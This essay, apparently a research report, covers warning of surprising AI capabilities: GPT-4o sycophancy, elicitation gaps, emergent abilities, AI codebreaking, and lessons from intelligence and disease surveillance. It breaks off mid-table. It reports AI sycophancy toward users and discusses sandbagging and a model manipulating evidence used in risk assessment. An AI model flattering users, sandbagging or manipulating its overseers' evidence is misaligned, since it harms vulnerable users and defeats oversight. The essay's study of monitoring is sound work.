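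The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports that 24 of its 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and notes that this coincided with the model's documented sycophancy. The timing is suggestive but fairly weak evidence of a link, because many more people were using chatbots by then and clinicians had more reason to ask about them. ChatGPT was also the matching search term for only 54% of the cases.

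### The tests OpenAI added

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

The first scores were poor, which suggests that the tests were overdue. GPT-5's August 2025 version behaved as OpenAI wanted in only 27% of difficult conversations about mental health and 51% of those about emotional reliance. By October, OpenAI had raised these scores to 93% and 98%.

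Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, finding 39% fewer undesired responses from the October model than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so no automated score can establish what a good reply is. In a separate March 2026 study, outside researchers gave psychotic prompts to three versions of ChatGPT. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three often responded inappropriately or only partly appropriately, although GPT-5 did better than the free product.

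OpenAI has since made its tests more realistic by having a simulated user talk to the model at length and adapt to its replies. In August 2026, these tests produced a warning about the new GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on this update to ChatGPT's models, shows that 9.9% of the model's replies in the self-harm conversations broke OpenAI's safety rules, compared with 3.3% for the model it was replacing. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model because it had seen no increase in bad responses during a trial with real users.

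Something similar had happened in April 2025, when OpenAI also gave good results from users more weight than a warning from testers. The company had promised afterwards to block launches over such warnings "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" (an A/B test compares two versions on real users).

OpenAI had better evidence in 2026 than in 2025. The 2026 trial looked for harmful responses, whereas the 2025 trial measured whether people liked the model. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so the 9.9% doesn't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI also published the bad result and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

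But a trial can easily miss a change in something so rare. If a trial included 100,000 people for a week, about 150 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, based on OpenAI's earlier estimate of 0.15%. If the share of those people who received an unsafe reply tripled from 1% to 3%, the count would rise from one or two people to four or five, which could easily be chance. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the trial with its result, so readers can't tell how reassuring the result should be.

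The August report's table of contents lists mental health but no sycophancy test. OpenAI may run one without publishing it, since the company said in August 2025 that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But sycophancy led to all this testing, and a published score for each update would let outsiders see whether it was coming back.

### A tendency rather than a capability

One could object that no list of capabilities would have caught this. Nearly any chatbot can flatter a user on request, and the April update only changed how often the model did so without being asked.

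This is a good objection to relying on capability tests alone. Better elicitation would not have helped, because OpenAI needed to know what the model did in ordinary conversations. A small update, such as one to a model's personality, can also change a tendency without adding new abilities, so it might never trigger a rule like Google's for repeating full assessments.

The objection doesn't justify leaving tendencies off a watch list, though. The EU's code of practice names tendencies as well as capabilities, and the AI Security Institute now tests whether models attack outsiders without instruction. OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy, so it could have tested for the behavior without calling it a capability.

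This kind of harm would have been a poor fit for the Preparedness Framework, which is reserved for harms that are far larger and harder to correct. OpenAI reversed the update within days, although harms such as suicide cannot be reversed. A harm that affects a small share of a very large number of users needs a monitoring list with a lower threshold for inclusion.

### The list, the test or the testers

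The omission from the framework therefore mattered least. Sycophancy was a known problem that OpenAI had not included in its release tests, so this was mainly a case of *listed but not measured*. With a poor score on sycophancy, the uneasy testers would have had a number to weigh against the good ones, and everyone would have known what was wrong.

OpenAI also gave the testers' unease too little weight, though this is easier to see in hindsight. Experienced testers probably find something slightly off in many harmless updates, and a company that cancelled a release each time would rarely improve anything. It could instead delay the release for a week while someone works out what is bothering the tester and tests for it. OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so waiting a week would have done it very little harm.

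## Step-by-step reasoning and codebreaking: could these surprises have been caught?

OpenAI knew about sycophancy but had no test for it. Even when a test exists, it can greatly underestimate an ability. In 2022, researchers found that language models were much better at arithmetic than anyone had measured. In 2026, AI companies discovered that their models could find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet. Both abilities look predictable now, so it is fairer to ask what an inexpensive test could have shown a year earlier, using only what people knew then.

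### One added sentence

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a question. The model wrote out its reasoning, and they then fed that text back to it and asked for the final answer. They did no extra training.

| Model | Test | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, a later version of OpenAI's GPT-3 | MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
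| text-davinci-002 | GSM8K (harder word problems) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Google's PaLM | MultiArith | 25.5% | 66.1% |
| Google's PaLM | GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% |
| Original GPT-3 | MultiArith | 3.3% | 19.0% |

This is a clear case of *measured with weak elicitation*, because the models already had the ability but the usual way of asking didn't bring it out. Weak elicitation can also exaggerate a discovery. On StrategyQA, a test of common sense, the added sentence seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. The gain disappeared when Kojima and colleagues changed only how they asked for the final answer, which raised the score without the sentence to 54.3%.

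OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 2020 paper. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that this paper came out 19 months before the one that made step-by-step prompting widely known, and suggests that it may be impossible to evaluate a model reliably before releasing it.

Some users had found the trick much earlier. According to the writer Gwern, people playing with GPT-3 in July 2020 noticed that it failed at simple multiplication but often succeeded if a fictional character worked through the problem in steps. Enthusiasts discussed this widely, and several academic groups later rediscovered it. In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell warned in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that the usual prompts might not reveal all of a model's abilities. They also suggested telling the model to split a problem into steps, but didn't measure how well this worked across a range of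 tests. When Kojima and colleagues later tried that instruction on text-davinci-002, the model scored 72.2% on MultiArith.

So a simple test was possible in May 2021, because the arithmetic questions dated from 2015, the prompt was public and people outside OpenAI were already using GPT-3. But the test would not have produced the jump to 78.7%, because text-davinci-002 was trained on data up to June 2021 and so didn't exist yet. On the original GPT-3, the added sentence raises the score only to 19.0%, which a busy tester might have ignored. A slightly more thorough test, with eight solved examples in the prompt, would have been harder to dismiss. The original model scores 8.1% if the examples give only answers and 44.3% if they show the reasoning.

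A tester could have found this ability without guessing the exact words. Kojima and colleagues tried nine phrases that encouraged reasoning, and all of them raised text-davinci-002's accuracy to at least 45.7%. Seven irrelevant or misleading phrases, including "Abrakadabra!", left it below 19%. Knowing to try phrases that encouraged reasoning would have been harder, because a tester could equally have changed the examples, the format or the model's settings.

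Matuschak is right that a test before release can't prove what a model will never do. But this example supports that view less than it first appears to, because curious users found the technique within months of GPT-3's announcement. If a developer had given a few dozen such users early access and measured the abilities they reported, it would probably have found this one before release.

### Do abilities jump?

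Better prompts don't explain every surprise. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argue that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

Step-by-step reasoning looks like a capability that tests on small models would have missed. Kojima and colleagues tested the original GPT-3 in four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. With the sentence "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, the models with 0.3, 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters scored 1.7%, 2.2% and 2.3%. The model with 175 billion scored 19.0%. Anyone who had tested only the three smaller models would have concluded that the sentence was useless.

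In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps are a "mirage" created by the scoring. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. Steady progress on each digit then looks like a sudden leap in the score, as with the ten-step attack described earlier. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 60% to 95%, its chance of getting all five right rises from 8% to 77%.

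MultiArith also scores only the final answer, so partial credit might have revealed some progress in the smaller models. The large size gap between the last two models makes the jump look sharper too.

Scoring can't explain every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Real jumps can therefore happen, but one carefully defined problem can't show how common they are. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey with a similar title to the original paper, finds that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not others. In some cases, training the same model from different random starting points gives two distinct groups of results, one with the ability and one without.

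That last finding suggests a way to get some warning from small models. Suppose a small model gains an ability in 1 of 20 training runs and a medium-sized one gains it in 6 of 20. A company that trained each once would probably not see the ability in either, but 20 runs of each would show it becoming more likely with size. Small models are cheap enough to train 20 times, but frontier models are not. The company would still have to know which ability to test for, and the survey concludes that extrapolating from smaller models remains difficult.

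A criminal needs the whole attack to work, so a leap from 8% to 77% is a real increase in danger even if the underlying skill improved steadily. But a safety team can use that steady improvement as a warning if someone scores the parts of the attack as well as the whole.

### From HAWK to the joint statement

Codebreaking, or *cryptanalysis*, means finding weaknesses in the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. A flaw in one of these methods affects every program that uses it, whereas a hacker usually exploits a mistake in a single program. Replacing a flawed method can take years.

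| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| June | Anthropic tells the designers of HAWK, a proposed security standard, that the model has found a weakness |
| From the summer | AI companies privately tell the US government about faster progress than they expected |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes the HAWK result |
| 2 December | US agencies warn the public about new discoveries by AI companies |
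| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer check, for instance, that a website is genuine. Its designers intended it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, supervised a group of Mythos Preview agents in an attack on HAWK. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

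The attack cut the expected work of recovering HAWK's smallest key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems.

Anthropic spent a similar sum on a weakened version of AES, one of the most widely used encryption methods. The model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best known one, though still far too slow to use. At first, it did not attempt the problem and replied that existing attacks could not be improved. A researcher had to insist that it look for new ideas. A short test with an ordinary prompt would have recorded a failure, much as the arithmetic tests had before 2022.

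The later discoveries were more serious. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's new quantum-resistant standards. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

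*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies likewise saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up the same change. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the government had also asked the companies to pause this research, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

The companies responded to their findings by telling the government, restricting access and adding safeguards. Outsiders can't judge how quickly they acted, because the joint statement withholds the exact dates of the discoveries as well as the methods. Keeping the methods secret is sensible, but a rough date would help attackers much less, and it would show whether the public warning came weeks or many months after the first finding.

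### On the lists only as cyberattack

The companies and governments had listed cyberattacks as a general category. Codebreaking was not among Anthropic's 2025 examples, and OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't mention it, though a heading as broad as the AI Security Institute's "cyber misuse" could include it. A team that uses such broad headings can believe it has covered a skill that nobody is measuring.

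Some tests did exist. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) mostly used classical ciphers and simple encodings, such as the Caesar cipher and Morse code. *AICrypto* (2025) was more demanding. The 17 models it covered already matched or beat human experts on multiple-choice questions and proofs, but did less well on practical challenges. Those challenges contained planted weaknesses, which are easier to find than an unknown flaw in a serious design.

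A systematic test on real designs came only in July 2026, at the same time as the HAWK result. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academics and Anthropic, gave five models 191 tasks. The models broke 65% to 86% of the 49 designs that already had practical attacks. The researchers also weakened the stronger designs to three levels of difficulty, so that progress would show before a model could break the full version. The best model, Claude Mythos 5, broke 36% of the easiest weakened versions, 17% of the hardest weakened versions and 9% of the full-strength designs.

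The five models together broke 14 of the stronger designs at full strength, but only two because of a flaw in the design itself. Most of the other 12 had programming errors in the sample code.

Memory could also inflate the results, since a model may have read about a known attack in training. To check this, Fluri and colleagues tested six models on a design called AIMer. Researchers had published an efficient attack on it only after the models' training data ended. Four of the six still broke at least one version of the task, so memory can't explain all the success.

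Outsiders may find this kind of test harder to run on future models. Fluri and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work, and they could use Mythos 5 only through their colleagues at Anthropic. Companies have good reason to block requests for help with codebreaking, but they should make exceptions for approved testers so that better safeguards don't leave the public with less warning of new capabilities.

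### Was mathematics an early sign?

Codebreaking depends heavily on mathematics, and AI had been improving quickly at it. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The *AICrypto* results on proofs appeared the same month. Over the following year, models solved several open research problems.

The ease of checking results was also a more specific reason to expect progress, because it lets a model try thousands of bad ideas and keep the one that works. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptographer's blog, points out that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. Many recent results in mathematics were also easy to check because they came with proofs that a computer could verify.

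The sign looks stronger in hindsight than it was at the time. Anthropic cites its model's solution of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, as part of the background to the HAWK attack. But it announced that solution in July 2026, after it had told HAWK's designers about the attack. The Olympiad result came early enough to serve as a warning, but it was equally a sign of coming progress in physics, engineering and finance, and it didn't show when progress in any field would come. It justified commissioning a codebreaking test in the summer of 2025, although it was a poor basis for predicting the HAWK result.

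That test would probably have been reassuring. Anthropic says that a year before HAWK, models couldn't break the most basic ciphers, so a trial on real designs in July 2025 might have produced scores near zero. A single test would have done more harm than good if a team had taken the result as a reason to stop looking. A team that repeated the test every three months, using weakened designs and firmly encouraging the model to keep trying, would have had a good chance of seeing scores rise before June 2026.

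Researchers could check this guess by running CryptanalysisBench on models from mid-2025, if those are still available. If the old models broke some of the easiest versions, testing them in mid-2025 would have given a warning. If they broke none, even a well-designed test would have given less than a year's notice.

### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasters could in principle warn of a new ability before any model has it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested how well they do this in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known first. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on the four AI benchmark questions.

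| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in all four cases. These errors are closer to one mistake than to four, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have made all of them. The forecasters expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they weren't simply cautious about technology.

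In all four cases, somebody had thought of the event, and the error was about timing. The record is good evidence that forecasters can expect a listed ability years later than it arrives. But because a tournament can score only the questions that somebody thought to ask, the record can't show how often an important ability was never listed.

Shorter-term forecasts may be more useful to a safety team. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in a similar exercise for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. A one-year forecast is also closer to how often teams review their lists.

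Forecasters who do well over a year aren't necessarily a team's best guides to distant dangers. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of existential risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, although combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Organisers could measure the other kind of error by asking participants to propose abilities as well as estimate dates. A year later, they could list the main surprises and count how many of them participants had proposed. They would need to record the proposals in advance, because after July 2026 many people could sincerely believe they had predicted codebreaking.

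## What intelligence warning offers

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament considered the right AI milestones but expected them too late. Military intelligence services also find dates hard to predict, so they put much of their effort into checking whether a potential enemy is already doing what it would have to do before an attack. They call this *warning analysis*. One of the fullest accounts is *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), which began as a classified textbook in the early 1970s. Grabo had specialised in the subject for the US government since 1949.

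### How an indicator list works

In Grabo's usage, an *indicator* is a step that an adversary must or may take while preparing to attack. An *indication* is information that the adversary is taking it. For example, "the army calls up surgeons" is an indicator, and a report that the army has called up half the surgeons at a border hospital is an indication.

Analysts build and use a list in four stages:

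1. *Write down the steps.* Some follow from logic, since every army has to supply its troops with ammunition. Others come from the country's military doctrine, or from what it did in its last crisis.
2. *Turn each step into something observable.* "Mobilisation" is too broad to look for, so analysts may split it into a dozen or more items.
3. *Assign collection.* Somebody has to look for each item. A long general list tends to stay in the safe, so Grabo favours short lists of what to look for in a particular city or area.
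4. *Decide when to tell decision-makers.*

Grabo treats the last stage as a matter of judgement, and writes that ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even in a major crisis, a country may take only a small fraction of the listed steps, and collectors will notice fewer still. If it took 30 steps out of 100 and collectors noticed a third of them, analysts would see ten, and those who waited for fifty would give no warning before the attack.

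Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, do propose a formal rule, which weighs the cost of an alert against the cost of warning too late. In simplified form, an analyst should warn now if:

(chance that waiting leaves too little time to respond) × (cost of being unprepared) > cost of an alert

If being unprepared would do 50 times as much harm as an alert, the analyst should warn once the chance of an attack before preparations are complete passes 2%. An organisation that needs six months to prepare should therefore warn much earlier than one that needs a week. These harms are hard to estimate. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to the attack on Pearl Harbor, but found no record of how American leaders had weighed them, so they used their own figures. The model also assumes that an attack will come eventually, so an alert can be premature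 but never false, whereas nobody can assume that an AI capability will eventually emerge.

Intelligence agencies used to classify indicators as long-range, intermediate or short-range, but most stopped because this misled people. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since May. Grabo also cites a study of 162 military operations with planned start dates. About 44% started late and 5% started early. An attack may follow a lull, because the large, visible preparations are already complete.

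### Pearl Harbor: signals and noise

Japanese aircraft attacked the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. A Hoover Institution account lists some of the earlier signs. On 3 December, officials in Washington learned that Japanese diplomatic posts were to destroy their codes. On 6 December, the FBI saw members of the Japanese consulate in Honolulu burning papers. Hours before the attack, a US destroyer identified a Japanese submarine in the harbour.

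Wohlstetter's classic 1962 study *Pearl Harbor* explains why these signs did not produce a warning. Evidence of the real attack (*signals*) was mixed with evidence pointing elsewhere (*noise*), such as to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Different agencies held different pieces of evidence, secrecy rules kept some of the pieces apart, and earlier false alarms had made officials less responsive. The burning of papers was also good evidence that war was near, but it gave little indication of where the war would start.

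One of the most informative signs was that, after 26 November, American listening stations picked up nothing they could attribute to Japan's aircraft carriers. Their last report had said that the "best indications" put the carriers in home waters, and naval intelligence treated this as certain. Over the next ten days, analysts reported "no indications of any movement". They may have meant that they didn't know where the fleet was, but a reader could easily conclude that it was still in port.

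Blum and Paté-Cornell estimate that, with at least one listening station working, the chance of hearing nothing from the carriers for half a day was 80% if they were in home waters or the open ocean. The chance was 20% if they were near the islands Japan controlled in the central Pacific, where heavy radio traffic was normal. Each silent half-day therefore quadrupled the odds that the carriers were in the open ocean rather than near the islands. But the silence was no evidence that the fleet was at home rather than in the open ocean, because it was equally likely in both places. Grabo argues in a shorter book, *Warning Intelligence* (1987), that the United States could have avoided the disaster by using all its available reconnaissance to search for the fleet.

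AI safety reports can mislead in the same way. A team could write "We found no evidence of sandbagging" after a thorough search or after hardly searching, so a report should state how likely the search was to find the behaviour if it was there.

However, better sorting of signals might not have been enough. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor Estimating*, an article released by the CIA, mainly blames a faulty national stereotype. The foreword to Wohlstetter's book similarly warns of "a poverty of expectations". In July 1941, an Army analysis used by war planners in Washington listed five likely Japanese objectives and left out Hawaii, even though two commanders in Hawaii had written in March that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive with no warning from intelligence.

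### The 1973 war: a fixed assumption

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had plenty of information about their preparations but interpreted it using an assumption that Israelis now call "the Concept". According to this assumption, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, found that relying on the Concept was a main cause of the intelligence failure.

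The Concept had begun as a reasonable reading of good evidence about Egyptian thinking. But in late 1972, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight without waiting for the aircraft. The assumption was now out of date, but each new sign still seemed to have a harmless explanation. Egypt's troops near the Suez Canal were holding an exercise, and the Soviet advisers' families might have suddenly flown home because of a diplomatic quarrel. Israel had also called up some reserves during a scare in the spring of 1973, and no attack came, which made the Concept look even sounder. A clear warning reached Israel's leaders in the early hours of 6 October, and the attack began that afternoon.

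American analysts did no better. Batchelder, in *Combating Surprise*, quotes a US post-mortem that called their analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

More information would probably not have helped much, since analysts would have explained it away too. Grabo describes colleagues who could find an innocent reason for every indication and so never had to consider them together. A precaution that takes little effort is to write beside each important assumption what would show that it no longer holds, who will check, and when. An AI company could do this for the assumption METR's review of Anthropic mainly relied on, which is that the models are not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage.

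### Why some failures may be inevitable

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable, for three main reasons. First, the evidence is usually ambiguous until it is too late. Second, the leaders who receive it are busy and have views of their own. Betts thought these leaders caused more of the famous failures than the people who collected or analysed the information. Third, most remedies create problems that partly cancel their benefits. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms and people stop listening. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the majority, colleagues may learn to ignore that person. If more agencies give their opinions, leaders can choose the one they already prefer.

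Grabo's cases support much of this. In 1939 and 1940, a senior German intelligence officer told the Dutch about nearly every date Hitler set for attacking them. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times. When the officer gave the correct date a week ahead, the Dutch did not even put their forces on alert. Analysts also have reasons to stay quiet. After the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, Grabo asked a competent intelligence officer why the agencies had not called the invasion probable, and he replied that they were afraid of being wrong. Analysts look foolish if they predict an attack that doesn't come, but they can plead a lack of evidence if they miss a real one.

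Betts's argument about leaders applies fully to AI, but his argument about ambiguous evidence applies less. A laboratory can repeat a doubtful test with better prompts, more computing time or different testers, which Israel could not do when it was assessing the Egyptian army. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) places warnings on a spectrum from full success to complete failure, so even if a team can't avoid every surprise, it can make many of them smaller. Betts recommended modest improvements to warning, along with policies that still work when no warning comes. For an AI company, that means having some safeguards ready before any alert.

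### Do structured techniques help?

Intelligence agencies have tried to correct errors like the one in 1973 with structured techniques, set procedures for thinking through a problem. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst makes a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. This is meant to reduce *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Official handbooks in the United States and Britain include the technique.

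The evidence that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) works is weak. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without ACH. The analysts who used it did not follow all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. They also made less use of information about how common each possibility was to begin with. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), found that the ACH group's probability estimates were less coherent and slightly less accurate than the other group's.

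Part of the problem may be the method itself. Dhami, Belton and Mandel point out that ACH can depart from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, when some explanations start out much likelier than others. Suppose military exercises are 20 times as common as attacks, and a certain troop movement is four times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. When analysts see that movement, an exercise is still five times as likely as an attack, but an ACH table could easily favour the attack.

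Later experiments were not much more encouraging. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 participants evidence of varying reliability, and ACH did not make their probability estimates more coherent. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), a study of 161 people found that the usual ACH table did not reduce confirmation bias, but swapping its rows and columns did. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts did not show the bias in the first place.

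A much simpler method did reduce the average error, by 61%. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. An AI safety team could do this in an afternoon.

These experiments don't test indicator lists, and the evidence on whether the lists work comes mostly from cases that practitioners such as Grabo have chosen. Writing a list is still worthwhile, because it forces people to decide in advance what would change their minds. Grabo suspects that the lists may be most useful for what analysts learn while preparing them.

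### An indicator list for automated AI research

Some warning specialists have begun to apply their methods to technology. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that early warning is increasingly essential because it may be too late to shape a new technology once people are using it. Automated AI research is a good capability to try these methods on because OpenAI and Anthropic already have thresholds for it.

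Anthropic's policy covers automated research in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but the company evaluates AI research first. Its first reason is that AI research probably suits its models' present strengths and is easier to assess than research in other fields. Its second is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. The second reason is stronger, because the first has the same weakness as G42's preference for measurable dangers.

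OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can be met in either of two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. The second, a lagging indicator, is a model generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI will have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate by the time the lagging indicator is met.

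Anthropic's threshold includes the doubling in the pace of AI progress described earlier. A model also reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The doubling is a much lower bar than OpenAI's fivefold increase, though the two companies measure from different baselines.

The list below adds some earlier signs. Their timings are judgements, and experience with time-phased military lists is a reason not to rely on their order.

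| Indicator | Who can see it | How early it moves | What could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research work that AI leads | The company | Very early | People re-rate a random sample and find a much smaller share |
| Success on new research problems, judged blind against human work | The company, and outside testers with access | Early | Other researchers can't reproduce the results |
| Share of computing used for experiments that AI chose | The company, and auditors with access | Early to middle | Few of the experiments lead to anything that staff use |
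| Slowdown when a team works without AI | The company | When research starts to speed up | Teams without AI finish just as fast |
| Company hires fewer researchers while releasing more | Anyone | Middle to late | Budget cuts or extra computing explain it |
| Pace of progress across several models | The company first, the public after release | Late | More staff or computing explains it, or the pace soon falls back |

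For the first indicator, Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the company should have people check a sample of those ratings.

AI's share of the work is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If research tasks had to be done one after another, AI did its 26% instantly, and people did the rest at their previous speed, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, AI would have to do 50% of the work to double the speed, and 80% to reach OpenAI's fivefold increase. METR's estimate that the speed of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled therefore suggests that AI was also speeding up work that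 people led, which the 26% doesn't include.

The fourth indicator would provide evidence about cause, which the other indicators do not. A company could randomly choose a few teams to work without AI for two weeks and compare how much they finished with how much other teams did. This would be expensive and unpopular, and people who have come to rely on AI might do worse without it than they would have before they had it.

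### When to tell the company's leaders

Grabo was right that a count of indicators can't replace judgement, but a company can use a fixed rule to decide when its leaders must look at the evidence. The rule could require the safety team to brief them within a week if any two of the first four indicators rose sharply in the same quarter, or if the last one moved at all. The leaders would then have to record what they decided and why. Without such a rule, staff who are afraid of being wrong can keep waiting for one more result.

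The briefing should include any minority opinion. Grabo observed that in crises the most accurate judgements often came from a minority within each agency, and that adding more people to the discussion tended to dilute them. A safety team that sends its leaders only an agreed summary may leave out the most useful judgements.

### Where the comparison fails

A laboratory monitors its own product, which is mostly an advantage because it can read the logs, repeat the tests and stop the work, whereas the US Navy had to search an ocean. But it also means the laboratory may use the product to do the monitoring. Anthropic warns that, once AI has automated this research, it might also do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and be capable of manipulating the evidence. Even an honest model could make the same mistakes when rating as when doing research. At least some of the indicators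 should therefore rely on people and on records that the models can't edit.

AI safety teams also face no single adversary with a plan. Warning analysts worry about intentions, but AI companies say openly that they are trying to automate research, so the uncertainty is whether and when they will succeed. Several companies could reach the threshold by different routes, so a list based on one company's methods might miss another's. Only one of Grabo's three sources for a list, logic, carries over well. AI companies have no equivalent of an enemy's military doctrine, and nobody has yet watched a company fully automate its research and recorded which signs came first. Experts' maps of milestones could fill part of this gap, though their warnings are largely untested.

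The most serious difference is that the company has a commercial interest in what its monitoring finds. An intelligence agency may want to protect its reputation, but it doesn't sell what it monitors. Under OpenAI's framework, reaching Critical means halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which gives it a strong reason to find another explanation for a worrying result. Commercial interest can also push a company to overstate its progress, since one that is raising money may want investors to hear that its AI is speeding up its research. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the danger is greater than the company admits. They need to see the underlying data, but they can't see four of the six indicators in the table unless the company gives them access.

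## What disease surveillance offers

Public health agencies monitor a very large number of viruses and bacteria for the few that might cause an epidemic, and they don't have the resources to study them all. Like AI safety teams, they have no single adversary whose plan they could uncover. They have developed ways to rank threats, sift unverified reports and take routine samples, and AI teams could borrow parts of each.

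### Scoring a flu virus

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool to compare flu viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. Experts assess two risks separately. *Emergence* is the risk that the virus will start to spread steadily from person to person. *Impact* is the risk that it would seriously harm public health if it did. There are ten elements to score from 1 to 10, and each expert scores only those they know well. CDC averages the scores for each element, multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results.

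*Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) describes how the weights were set. A panel of 29 experts ranked the elements for each question, which is easier than agreeing on exact weights, and a formula turned the ranks into weights. The top element gets (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10 ≈ 0.293. The second drops the 1 from the sum and gets 0.193, and the last gets only 0.010.

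The table shows the scores from the CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024) for an H5N1 bird flu virus that had infected a person in Texas. A higher score always means more risk.

| Element | Score | Emergence weight | Adds to emergence | Impact weight | Adds to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
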